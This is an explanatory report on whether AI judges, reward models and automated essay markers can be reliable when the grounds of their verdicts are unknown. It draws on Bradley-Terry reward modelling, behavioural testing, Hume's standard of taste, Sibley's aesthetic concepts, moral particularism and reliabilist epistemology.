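# Can a model's evaluative judgments be reliable while their grounds remain unknown?

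## Reliable judgments, their grounds, and the models that make them

AI models now grade school essays, rank pictures by how much people will like them, score other AI models' answers and flag text as harmful. Each of these is an *evaluative judgment*, a verdict that something is good, beautiful, harmful or the like, or better or worse than something else. People often act on these verdicts even though nobody knows which features of the essay or picture produced them.

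No More Marking, a company that has assessed pupils' writing since 2017, provides an example from schools in England and Wales. It gives a judge, either a teacher or a large language model, two pieces of writing and asks which is better. The company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains that the judge makes one holistic choice instead of working through a rubric. An algorithm then combines many such choices into a scale that places every piece. Suppose a model and an experienced teacher read the same two essays and pick the same one. Asked why, the teacher says the winner "has a voice", while the model gives a fluent paragraph about structure and evidence. Neither reply establishes what led to the choice. No More Marking says it prompts the model with relevant criteria, but this doesn't show what the model responds to.

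### Grounds, stated reasons and cues

The *grounds* of a verdict are the features of the judged thing that actually produce it, whether or not anyone can name them. *Stated reasons* are what a person or a model says the verdict rests on. The two can match, and an explanation that correctly reports what a model relies on is a *faithful explanation*. A *cue* is any single feature, relevant or not, that can affect a verdict, such as the length of an essay or a famous author's name above a poem.

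A model may recognise a cue without relying on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures recognition and reliance separately. "Availability" is whether a model can identify a cue when asked directly, and "influence" is how strongly the cue affects the model's judgment when several cues compete. For essays, a tester could ask the model whether a piece cites any source, which tests only recognition, then delete the citation and see whether the verdict changes, which gives evidence about the verdict's grounds.

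People who call a judge's grounds unknown may mean that the judge cannot state them. This is trivially true of a standard reward model, a kind of scoring model described below, because it outputs only a number. It is also true of the teacher who can say only that an essay has a voice. An outsider might still work out what that teacher is responding to by comparing a few hundred of the teacher's choices with features of the essays.

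"Unknown" may also mean that outside observers have searched for the grounds and failed to find them. That is a stronger claim, and how much weight it deserves depends on which cues the observers tested, how many cases they used, and whether they could inspect the judge's internal workings.

The grounds may also be unknown because nobody has looked for them. This is true of a school that buys AI marking without testing it, or a laboratory that copies a judging prompt from a published paper. Their ignorance is no evidence that the grounds are strange or hard to find. An afternoon spent editing essays and comparing the marks might reveal them. Model judges make it easy not to look, because they give reasons on request, and a reader who has a plausible explanation has less incentive to check it.

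### Right how often, about what, and by whose lights

*Reliability* is how often a judge's verdicts are right over a specified range of cases, measured against a specified standard. The *standard* is whatever the verdicts answer to: expert consensus, a later outcome, an independent fact. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write a judge as a function J(x, c) of an item x and a criterion c, and keep the correct verdict y\*(x, c) apart from the judge's own. In that notation, the reliability of J over a range of cases D is

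$$\text{reliability}(J) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,J(x,c) = y^*(x,c)\,]$$

The number can change when D or y\* changes, even if the judge stays the same. In an invented example, the longer of two essays is also the better one in 80 out of 100 pairs at one school. A judge that only counts words is right 80 times. The school then imposes a tight word limit, so length no longer goes with quality, and the same judge is right about 50 times, no better than chance. Word count was a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with the right answer in the test cases but does not make it right.

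Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, argue that agreement with human markers in one setting cannot show that a model marks dependably, because the agreement may not hold when the model, prompt or institution changes. They therefore collected marked psychology assignments from three British universities whose mark distributions differ.

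A claim that a judge is reliable should specify the standard of correctness as carefully as the range of cases. Chen and colleagues study whether scientific statements overreach their evidence. They treat the correct verdict as a fact about the statement and the evidence, though they still need human annotators to establish it. The standard is harder to set for poems. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. The only standard available is then what people choose, and a judge's reliability is its success at predicting those choices.

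Even "agreement with teachers" can refer to several quantities. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* compares the company's AI judges with teachers. The company first pools human and AI choices, most of them AI, into a scale, then counts an agreement whenever a teacher chose the piece that ended up higher on that scale. This is a sensible way to reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often a teacher and a model pick the same essay when both see the same pair.

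Measurement theorists use "reliability" more narrowly than this report does. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows their usage, in which a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if the scores reflect the concept the researchers set out to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable in this sense, although its readings are always wrong. The definition above instead follows reliabilist philosophers, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that tends to get things right.

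Consistency is also easier to measure than correctness, so evaluators may be tempted to rely on it alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines statistics from educational testing that can be calculated without knowing the correct verdicts. When a single judge uses a single prompt, the data contain no variation from the judge, so these statistics mix its errors with the make-up of the answers it scored. Measuring how often its pass or fail decisions are right requires cases with known correct verdicts.

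### What causes a verdict and what makes it correct

Suppose that one essay is better than another because its argument holds together. A model might choose that essay because of its argument, or because it uses a varied vocabulary, as pupils who argue well also tend to do. The choice is correct because the argument holds together, even if the vocabulary caused it.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave this separation a standard form, the lens model, which Laubrock (2026) applies to language models in *Represented but misread*. The lens model distinguishes a cue's validity, meaning how well it correlates with the truth about the thing judged, from how the judge uses it. Verdicts can be bad because the thing judged has no valid cues, or because the judge ignores valid cues or reads them the wrong way round.

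We also can't tell from a model's good verdicts what caused them. Corsi and colleagues observe that agreement is a property of a whole population of marks while the use of evidence is not, so two assessors can give the same mark after weighing entirely different evidence. Conversely, a researcher who discovers that vocabulary drives a model's choices doesn't yet know whether those choices are wrong. The discovery does help the researcher predict which essays the model is likely to misjudge, such as a well-argued one in plain words.

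### How a reward model learns to score

A *reward model* is a model that developers train on human preferences to output a score, and that they then use to train other models. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives the usual method. An annotator sees a request with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers take an existing language model and attach a small final component that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number r. They score both answers and turn the two scores into a predicted probability, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

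$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and adjusts them more when the model had rated that choice unlikely. Developers repeat this over a large set of pairs. Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, to be checked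 on pairs held back from training.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that an annotator may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the training data record only which answer the annotator preferred. Lambert adds the annotator's culture and even the interface they used to the factors that affect this preference. The model is never given the reasons for the choices, so it has to find some function of the text that reproduces them, and many functions might do so.

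*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that a single number captures them, that only the difference in scores matters, and that it makes no difference which annotator chose. It adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the same formula for pairs of images generated from one prompt.

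### How a language model becomes a judge

A *model judge* is a language model asked to score or compare pieces of work. It needs only a prompt, with no special training. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the method as joining the item to a context, usually a prompt template, and taking the model's output as the evaluation. Chehbouni and colleagues note that the item can be one answer, a pair or a longer list, with or without a reference answer. In an early version described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the model receives a reference answer and gives a grade from 1 to 10.

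The prompt for pairs is more familiar, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prints it in full. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers to a user's question, and to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. It also tells the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model must then write an explanation and finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The letter goes in double square brackets, so a short program can pick it out.

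The instruction to disregard length states what the prompt's writer wants, but nothing in the set-up enforces it. The explanation is likewise a stated reason, but the model writes it before giving a verdict, whereas a teacher often explains a choice after making it. The model generates the letter with the explanation already in its input, so the explanation could shape the verdict. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the sentence praising an answer's depth did so.

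### Testing from outside and explaining from inside

A *behavioural test* uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The one that Chen and colleagues propose has two halves. In the first, testers edit an item without changing the correct verdict, such as by reformatting it, and check that the judge's verdict stays the same. In the second, they make a small edit that changes the correct verdict, such as removing a hedge from a scientific claim, and check that the judge's verdict changes. Chen and colleagues remark that a thermometer welded to one reading would pass the first half. The test works on a commercial model whose internals nobody outside the company can see. Its results hold only for the judge, cases and kinds of edit used, and it does not test cues that no one thought to edit.

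A *mechanistic explanation* is an account of the internal computation that leads from input to verdict. With human judges, researchers can only infer from the judgments which cues the judges used. Laubrock stresses that a language model is a program, and that researchers can record, replace and restore every one of its internal states. They can copy a state from one run into another and see whether the verdict changes accordingly, or search those states for recognisable features with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. All of this requires access to the model's internals and much more work than running a set of test cases.

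For a single batch of school essays, the behavioural test may be enough. Deciding whether it is enough gets harder when models judge other models' work, because the verdicts affect the work that is judged next. In the simplest procedure that Lambert describes, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, score them all with a reward model, keep the best and train on those. Whatever raises the score, including shortcuts, becomes more common in the next model's answers. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the next model learns to write longer ones.

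The new answers also fall outside the range of cases on which the judge was tested, and the judge helped select them, so its measured reliability may not carry over. Developers can rerun the behavioural test on the new answers if they have a standard for judging them, but such a standard is harder to establish when the work is too difficult for people to check readily. A faithful mechanistic explanation could in principle reveal the judge's dependence on length before training began.

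## Philosophers on judging beauty and wrongness without rules

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), borrows a story from *Don Quixote* about two kinsmen of Sancho Panza who taste a cask of old wine that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but the first says it tastes slightly of leather and the second says it tastes of iron. The company laughs at them. When somebody empties the cask, there is an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

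Neither taster knew about the key. Each could name one taint but missed the one the other noticed, and neither could have said how the taint he tasted got into the wine. The people laughing tasted only wine, so these reasons didn't help them. If anything, the difference between the two reports made both men look foolish.

Hume adds that if nobody had emptied the cask, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate and their mockers' just as dull, though this would have been harder to prove. Finding the key gave bystanders a reason to believe the tasters but didn't change how well they could taste. Whether a judge is reliable is therefore a different question from whether anyone has shown it. If nobody has looked for proof, the lack of it is no evidence that a judge is bad, but it's no reason to trust the judge either. Many people will claim to taste leather in wine that has none, and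 bystanders can't tell them from Sancho's kinsmen until someone empties the cask.

Even the key is weaker evidence than it seems in the story. Two men who separately name two parts of one object probably weren't just lucky, but they judged only one cask. The key also confirms only the taints they named, not their judgment that the wine was otherwise good.

*Hume and the Standard of Taste* compares Hume's version of the wine-tasting story with Cervantes's original. In Cervantes, one taster uses only the tip of his tongue, the other just sniffs, and nobody laughs at them. Hume added the mockery, which turns a tall tale about sensitive palates into a story about convincing other people. The study also doubts that critics of poetry have anything like the key that proved the tasters right. Hume's substitute is the "general rules of beauty". To silence a bad critic, you state a principle of art,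 show that it holds in works the critic already enjoys, and then show that it applies to the work the critic did not enjoy. The study notes that this appeals to what most people accept, whereas Sancho's kinsmen were right when the majority was wrong.

That objection seems right, but Hume also offers a better test. He says a good palate is proved by detecting small ingredients in a mixture, since anyone can taste a strong flavour. A tester can therefore choose a quality that everyone notices when it is strong and on its own, add a little of it to a mixture, and see who still detects it. Nobody needs to empty the cask to check, because the tester already knows what was added. This is a behavioural test in the terms of the last section. It shows who can detect leather in a wine, but not who is right about how much a trace of leather should count against it.

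### How to recognise a good critic

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who he says have five qualities. The first is delicacy, the ability to notice small things. The second is practice in the particular art, including repeated attention to the same work, because a first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought". Critics also need to have compared many works, since the coarsest painting impresses someone who has seen no others. They must put aside prejudice, such as bias from friendship with the author or from the habits of their own country. Finally, they need good sense to follow how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Hume thinks few people have all five.

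Hume himself asks how anyone could tell such critics from pretenders, and admits that the question is embarrassing. It leads to the best-known objection to the essay, which is that Hume's account is circular, because good art is whatever good critics endorse and good critics are the people who endorse good art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, more recent interpreters mostly follow Peter Kivy's 1967 reply that the five marks break the circle by letting us identify good critics without looking at their verdicts. But somebody must then decide whether a critic is delicate enough and has made the right comparisons, and those decisions seem to need good taste too, so the circle becomes a regress.

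Hume himself answers that whether someone is a good critic is a question of fact, which people can dispute with evidence like any other. Some marks of a good critic are easier to check this way than others. Anyone can count how many operas a critic has heard, and an assessor can test for prejudice by hiding the composer's name. The palate test checks part of delicacy. Good sense and the choice of comparisons are harder to check, because the assessor needs something close to the critic's own ability.

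The marks are useful only if people who have them tend to judge correctly, and checking that requires a standard of correctness. If the critics' joint verdict is the standard, then critics as a group cannot be wrong, and calling them reliable is true by definition. Hume offers lasting admiration as a partly independent check. Homer, he notes, pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases Paris and London. But this check is slow, and a critic can misjudge a work in the meantime. Hume himself thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to call a molehill as high as Tenerife, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since kept far more readers than Addison has.

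Hume also accepts that some disagreements have no right answer. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between them. Such cases are like the goldfish poems in the last section, where a judge could only predict preferences.

A large language model does not clearly meet Hume's criteria for a good critic, even though it has been trained on more poems than any critic has read and has no friends to favor. Exposure to many poems is at best a substitute for Hume's practice, which refines a feeling, and for Hume the verdict comes from that feeling. A model that had learned which poems critics praise could match their joint verdict without any delicacy of its own. Whether it lacks prejudice is, by Hume's own account, a question of fact, and someone would have to test it by changing the name above a poem and checking whether the model's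 judgment changed.

### Sibley's vase

Hume believed that general principles lie behind good taste, even if nobody has written them down. Two centuries later, Frank Sibley (1959) argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* that no such principles are available for a large class of judgments. Sibley divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale blues, or that a novel has many characters. Seeing that the painting is serene or the novel tightly knit also requires taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than personal liking. He calls words like "serene", "delicate" and "garish", which require taste to apply, aesthetic terms.

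The argument starts from the premise that aesthetic qualities depend on other features. If a vase is delicate, that is because of features such as its colour and the curve of its sides. So we can always ask what makes it delicate, even when the person who called it delicate can't say. Sibley says that a good critic often later "puts his finger on something" that strikes us as the right explanation. The viewer's judgment was already correct, and the critic explains what it depended on.

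Sibley considers progressively looser ways of listing the features that make things delicate, and rejects each of them. "Square" has strict conditions: four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, because no single ability is required. Playing chess well can count towards intelligence but never against it, and once a person has enough such abilities, nobody can deny that the person is intelligent. "Contract", an example Sibley takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, allows for exceptions. An offer and an acceptance can be enough, unless something such as fraud defeats them.

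Aesthetic terms don't fit even this last pattern. Suppose someone tells you that a vase you have not seen is pale pink, somewhat curving and lightly mottled. However many such details they add, you need not agree that the vase is delicate, because it might be insipid. The features that typically go with delicacy, such as slimness and pale colour, are nearly the same as those that go with looking washed out. Sibley says that a regular metre makes one poem strong and another monotonous. Alexander Nehamas, in *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment*, finds that obsessive social detail gives Proust's novel its power but makes the diaries of the Goncourt brothers boring.

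Rules can only exclude aesthetic descriptions. If a painting consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground, we can know without seeing it that it cannot be fiery or garish. Sibley calls such rules negative conditions. They give an outsider an easy way to check a critic, since anyone who calls that painting fiery has probably misunderstood the word. But the check catches only gross mistakes, and a critic who always passes it could still be unable to tell a delicate vase from an insipid one.

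Sibley denies that the rule is missing only because it would be too complicated to write down. Even if we had a name for every shade and curve, the shade that makes one picture delicate could spoil another, because the quality depends on the whole combination. This step is less secure than the others. It shows that we can't score features one at a time and add up the results, but it leaves open whether a rule could take the whole combination into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* states the dependence more precisely, saying that two things that differ aesthetically must also differ in some non-aesthetic way. A complete non-aesthetic description of a vase would therefore settle whether it is delicate, even if nobody could state a general law that predicts the answer. The entry also holds that a judgment can be correct without any law from which to deduce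 it.

Sibley is writing about what justifies a verdict, not what causes it, so his argument doesn't show that a particular critic's verdicts lack grounds. A lazy critic, for example, might respond only to pale colours.

Sibley considers a similar case, a man who has no aesthetic sensitivity and wants to hide it. The man studies what other people say and works out generalisations, and by "intelligent guessing" he often says the right thing. Sibley still denies that the man has seen that anything is delicate. A slight change in the object could ruin his calculations, and if we told him that a clumsy vase was delicate and invented an explanation, he would not detect the deception.

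Here Sibley runs together two complaints. One is that the man does not understand delicacy, and the other is a prediction that he will often be wrong. Sibley says the man might "frequently say the right things" but might as easily have been wrong. How often he would be wrong depends on his rules and on the vases he meets. If his rules still worked after small changes to the vases, the complaint about understanding would remain, but a museum that only needed its vases sorted could reasonably employ him. If they stopped working, his earlier success would have depended on shortcuts.

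### Do critics need no principles at all?

According to an earlier version of *Aesthetic Judgment*, Ted Cohen and Peter Kivy objected that Sibley had made taste too special, since anyone can tell a graceful line from an ungraceful one without a rare faculty. Some aesthetic terms also seem to have ordinary conditions for their use. Sibley had allowed that a description of a face with one rheumy eye, the other missing, a wart-covered nose and a greenish pallor might oblige us to call it ugly, and that thinner glassware is often more delicate, but he treated such cases as marginal. The entry replies that seeing that something is graceful still takes more than knowing its non-aesthetic features. This smaller claim seems fair, and it is enough to explain how someone can be right about a vase without being able to say why.

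Sibley sets aside overall verdicts, such as "this is a good painting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) discusses the debate over them using an example from Arnold Isenberg. A critic praises a painting and points to the wavelike contour of the figures in its foreground. As an argument, this would need the premise that any painting with such a contour is better for it, which nobody believes. Isenberg concludes that the critic is guiding other people to see what the critic saw.

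Two later philosophers tried to repair the premise. Stephen Davies restricted it to a type of work, so that a feature might improve every Italian Renaissance painting without improving paintings in general. John Bender weakened it to a claim about what tends to make works good. According to the entry, Davies's restriction probably doesn't remove every counterexample, and a critic using Bender's version could say only that a work is probably good, as if he had never seen it. Its reply to both is that people must judge some paintings good without the principle before they can discover that a feature tends to make paintings good.

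This is convincing as an account of where principles come from. But the entry concludes too quickly that a principle drawn from observations can be no sounder than the observations themselves. If a critic's mistakes are partly random, a rule drawn from a thousand of the critic's verdicts may average out some of those mistakes and be more accurate than the critic about the next painting. Experiments on human expertise, discussed later, test whether this happens.

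Nehamas goes further and denies that a verdict is a conclusion. On his view, to find a novel beautiful is to guess that it has more to offer and is worth more time. People often feel this way about a book they have just started. This view also changes what counts as being right, because the guess can turn out wrong as the reader spends more time with the novel. A reader who returns to it for ten years learns something about their first impression, and so does one who gives up after a week.

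### Moral judgment without principles

Some philosophers make similar claims about right and wrong. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a strong form of the view, that there are no defensible moral principles, and a more cautious form, that there may be some but good moral thinking does not depend on them. The entry also distinguishes two kinds of principle that a particularist might reject. Under an absolute principle, every broken promise is wrong, whatever else is true of the act. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but something else may outweigh it.

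The main argument against both is holism, the view that what a fact gives you reason to believe or do depends on the context. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Its appearance no longer supports "red" at all, rather than supporting it but being outweighed. Particularists claim that the same is true of moral reasons. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, and considerateness usually makes an act better, but it does not make it any better to wipe a torturer's brow while he works. Similarly, having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but it may not be if you had earlier promised not to keep your next three promises.

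Generalists, who think morality needs principles, can write the exceptions into the principle. They can say that a promise gives you a reason to act if the act is not immoral, nobody forced you to promise, and so on. Particularists reply that these added conditions play a different role from the promise. The fact that nobody forced you to promise allows the promise to be a reason, but is not itself a reason to do what you promised. The longer principle thus guarantees that something it mentions is a reason, and particularists see no need for that guarantee.

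Generalists have a stronger reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Reasons can vary with context in a regular way. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the act is otherwise permissible. This view is holist, because the same fact is a reason in some cases and not in others, but it is also a rule. So holism alone can't show that there are no moral principles, although it does make short principles harder to defend.

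Particularists and generalists also disagree about what an experienced judge has learned. Particularists compare it to knowing how to use the word "and". A competent speaker understands both "two and two make four" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder" without having one formula that covers both. Similarly, a good judge knows the various differences that cruelty can make to an act. The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge answer that nobody could apply such a skill to new cases unless the cases followed a pattern, with a limited number of reasons and of things that can cancel them. Critics reply that moral skill may be more modest than this argument assumes and may fail in entirely new circumstances.

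That last possibility is the worrying one for anyone relying on such a judge. A judge whose skill depends on a pattern will do badly where the pattern no longer holds, and if the judge can't describe the pattern, the judge can't say where that is.

John McDowell argues that a good person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way, not by applying principles. Part of this seeing is ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives the example of noticing that someone needs medical help. But the comparison with sight has limits, because we can also judge an act that nobody has performed yet, when there is nothing to look at. A quick, unreasoned verdict may also still involve rules. Grammar has rules, for example, but a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state them.

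Both sides of this dispute can accept that people sometimes reach a correct moral verdict without consulting a principle, but they disagree about whether there is a principle to find afterwards.

### People who cannot say why

In the late 1990s the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues studied what happens when people have a firm moral verdict and run out of reasons for it (Haidt, Björklund and Murphy, 2000, *Moral Dumbfounding*). They interviewed students about several stories, including one about an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. The obvious objections don't apply because the pair use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, suffer no distress and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they mentioned emotional harm, the interviewer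 pointed out that there was none. Many dropped one reason after another and kept the verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) concluded that a quick intuition usually produces the moral verdict, and that reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to defend it to other people. This raises a difficulty for the idea of moral perception, because the dumbfounded student may have felt only disgust when there was no wrongness to see. Sibley's viewer who can't explain the vase, by contrast, has seen something, and a good critic may find out what it was.

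One reply is that the students had reasons all along. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many people think harm is likely despite the story's assurances, or that incest is wrong in itself. When the researchers excluded people who endorsed such reasons, the rate of dumbfounding was no longer distinguishable from zero. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson has argued that the students could also have called the pair reckless. The pair could not have known that the story would end happily, and a drunk driver does something wrong even if he gets home safely.

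McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations?*, answered that ticking a reason on a questionnaire does not show that it produced the verdict. They excluded only people who had also mentioned the reason unprompted, and in later studies checked whether people applied it consistently to other cases. Few did, and dumbfounding reappeared. Their objection depends on the difference between stated reasons and grounds, and it looks sound. At least some people seem to hold moral verdicts whose grounds they can't state.

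But that does not make the verdicts wrong. Sancho's kinsmen judged the wine correctly without knowing about the key. The interviews do undermine the idea that certainty is a sign of good judgment, because the students who "just knew" would have sounded the same whether they had noticed a real wrong or only felt disgust. Disgust may often warn people away from real dangers, but it has also led many people to condemn interracial marriage with just as much conviction. To find out how far to trust disgust, we would have to compare the judgments it produces with a standard that doesn't rest on it.

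### When the verdict is "harmful"

Some verdicts of harm can eventually be checked against facts. If a moderator removes a post because it tells diabetics to stop taking insulin, doctors can say what happens to people who follow the advice. A verdict that something is beautiful can't be checked this way. Most verdicts of harm, however, can be checked only in part. Whether a joke about a religious group is harmful depends partly on whether it will lead to violence, which is a prediction. It also depends on whether the joke wrongs the group even if no violence follows, which is a moral question that hospital records can't settle.

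People can agree on a word of praise or blame and still disagree about which cases it fits. Hume says that everyone who speaks a language applauds elegance in writing and condemns bombast, but that they disagree when they come to particular books. He finds some of the same in morals. Homer and the French author Fénelon both admire prudence, but Homer's Ulysses lies readily, while the hero of Fénelon's epic would rather face danger than tell a lie. Similarly, two moderators could sign the same policy against harmful posts and then disagree about half the posts. We would learn little from the policy's wording about the standard they apply, and would have to see them judge examples.

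Hume also leaves less room for innocent disagreement about morality. He thinks readers should make allowances for ancient customs, such as princesses fetching their own water, but he counts it as a real fault in a poem if the poet describes vicious conduct without condemning it. He says that someone confident of a moral standard will rightly refuse to bend it for any author. Hume was very confident of his own, and his essay dismisses the Koran as a "wild and absurd performance". Many readers now would attribute that remark to the kind of prejudice that his good critic is supposed to set aside.

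People also usually act on a verdict of harm. *The Concept of the Aesthetic* describes Kant's version of this contrast, in which judging an act morally good brings a desire to perform it, while judging a thing beautiful commits us to nothing in particular. Someone can lose their job or their account over a mistaken verdict of "harmful", and may reasonably ask why. A critic can fairly say "Look again and you'll see it" about a vase, but that is a poor answer to someone whose post was removed while a similar one stayed up.

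Nehamas says that moral behaviour requires us to see how people are alike and deserve the same treatment, whereas in art we look for what makes a work different. Particularists and generalists agree that if two cases deserve different moral verdicts, there must be a relevant difference between them, but they disagree about whether the judge must be able to name it. Particularists such as Dancy don't have to require this in a theory of how good judges think. A moderator has to be stricter, because a judge who never has to name the difference can always assume there is one, and can favour friends without noticing.

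Alex King, in an essay on the literary critic Michael Clune's *A Defense of Judgment*, argues that expertise can rest on entirely tacit knowledge, and that when it does, outsiders are right to be sceptical. Both claims seem right. Hume, Sibley and Dancy give good reasons to think that a person can judge well before anyone has found a rule, but they offer much less help to an outsider choosing between two confident judges. The outsider needs to know how each judge did on earlier cases where someone could check the answer.

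## Philosophical arguments that reliability is enough, and objections

A good record on earlier cases helps an outsider choose between judges. Some philosophers go further and hold that such success makes a belief justified, even if the believer knows nothing about the record. This view is called process reliabilism, and its standard statement is Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979).

Goldman rejects the old assumption that anyone with a justified belief can say what justifies it. Suppose you once read in a good encyclopedia that Lincoln was born in 1809, and you still believe it but have forgotten the source. You couldn't defend the belief if challenged, but Goldman thinks it is still justified because of where it came from.

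Goldman argues that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one example, a man named Nelson believes a very complicated truth of mathematics. He could not have been wrong, since such a truth could not have been false, but he reached the belief by confused reasoning, and few people would call it justified. Goldman then compares causes of belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce a lot of errors, while seeing, remembering and careful reasoning mostly produce truths. His principle is that a belief is justified if a reliable cognitive process causes it, even if the person does not know that the process is reliable.

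Goldman defines a process as a procedure that turns inputs into beliefs and can run many times. It is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He does not specify the minimum share of true beliefs required but says it is below 100%, so a justified belief can be false.

Even good reasoning can give false results when it starts from false premises, so Goldman splits the principle in two. A process that takes no beliefs as input, such as seeing, must produce mostly true beliefs. One that works on earlier beliefs, such as inference or memory, only has to be conditionally reliable, meaning that its outputs are mostly true if its inputs are. Those earlier beliefs must also be justified, and so on back to the start. Goldman admits in a note that long chains cause trouble. If each of ten steps preserves the truth 95% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the chain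 succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), although every step counts as reliable. He explains that people formed their everyday idea of justification without noticing this. That explanation doesn't justify a school in relying on one model to summarise essays and another to mark the summaries.

### A clairvoyant and a human thermometer

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour used an imaginary man named Norman to show that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the case, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence either way about whether he has it or whether such a power is possible. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, with no accompanying image or voice. The belief is justified under Goldman's principle, but BonJour thinks it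 is plainly unjustified.

*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour*, teaching notes from Florida International University, explains the complaint as one about responsibility. Someone who accepts a belief with no reason to trust its source acts irresponsibly, even if the source is excellent. The notes also describe a second clairvoyant, Samantha, who believes that the President is in New York despite evidence that he is elsewhere.

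Goldman had already answered a case like Samantha's. Jones's parents, whom he has good reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are invented. Jones goes on believing the memories, which are genuine. Goldman agrees that Jones is not justified and adds a condition to his principle. The believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief if they had used it too. Jones and Samantha both fail this condition, because Jones could have thought about what his parents said and Samantha could have weighed the evidence about the President.

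Norman is a harder case for the reliabilist because he has no evidence about his power. A reliabilist might say that Norman, like most adults, has learned that beliefs with no apparent source are usually wrong, and should have applied that lesson to his own belief. Whether this reply works depends on details of Norman's life that BonJour left out.

According to the encyclopedia, Goldman later offered a different reply. People carry mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and they call a belief justified if it came from a process that resembles one on the reliable list. Clairvoyance resembles telepathy, which is on most people's unreliable list, so they reject Norman's belief even when someone tells them that his power works. The reply also addresses the opposite problem for the simple theory, where an unreliable process seems to produce justified beliefs. If a demon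 gave everyone false but perfectly lifelike perceptions, their eyesight would be unreliable, yet many people feel that the victims' beliefs would be justified. On Goldman's account, they feel this because eyesight is on their reliable list.

This is a plausible account of how people apply the word "justified", but it also means that their reaction to Norman is weak evidence about whether his belief is justified. Someone whose list predates language models has no entry for them and will judge them by their resemblance to something already on it, perhaps a calculator or a fortune-teller.

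Jack Lyons, also discussed in the encyclopedia, instead adds a condition about origins. He holds that beliefs that don't come from inference are justified only if they come from a system that develops through both learning and innate constraints, and whose workings the person can't observe as a train of reasoning. Eyesight meets this condition, but Norman's clairvoyance doesn't, because it seems to have arrived suddenly. But someone who had grown up clairvoyant might then be justified while knowing no more about the power than Norman does, and BonJour is unlikely to accept that.

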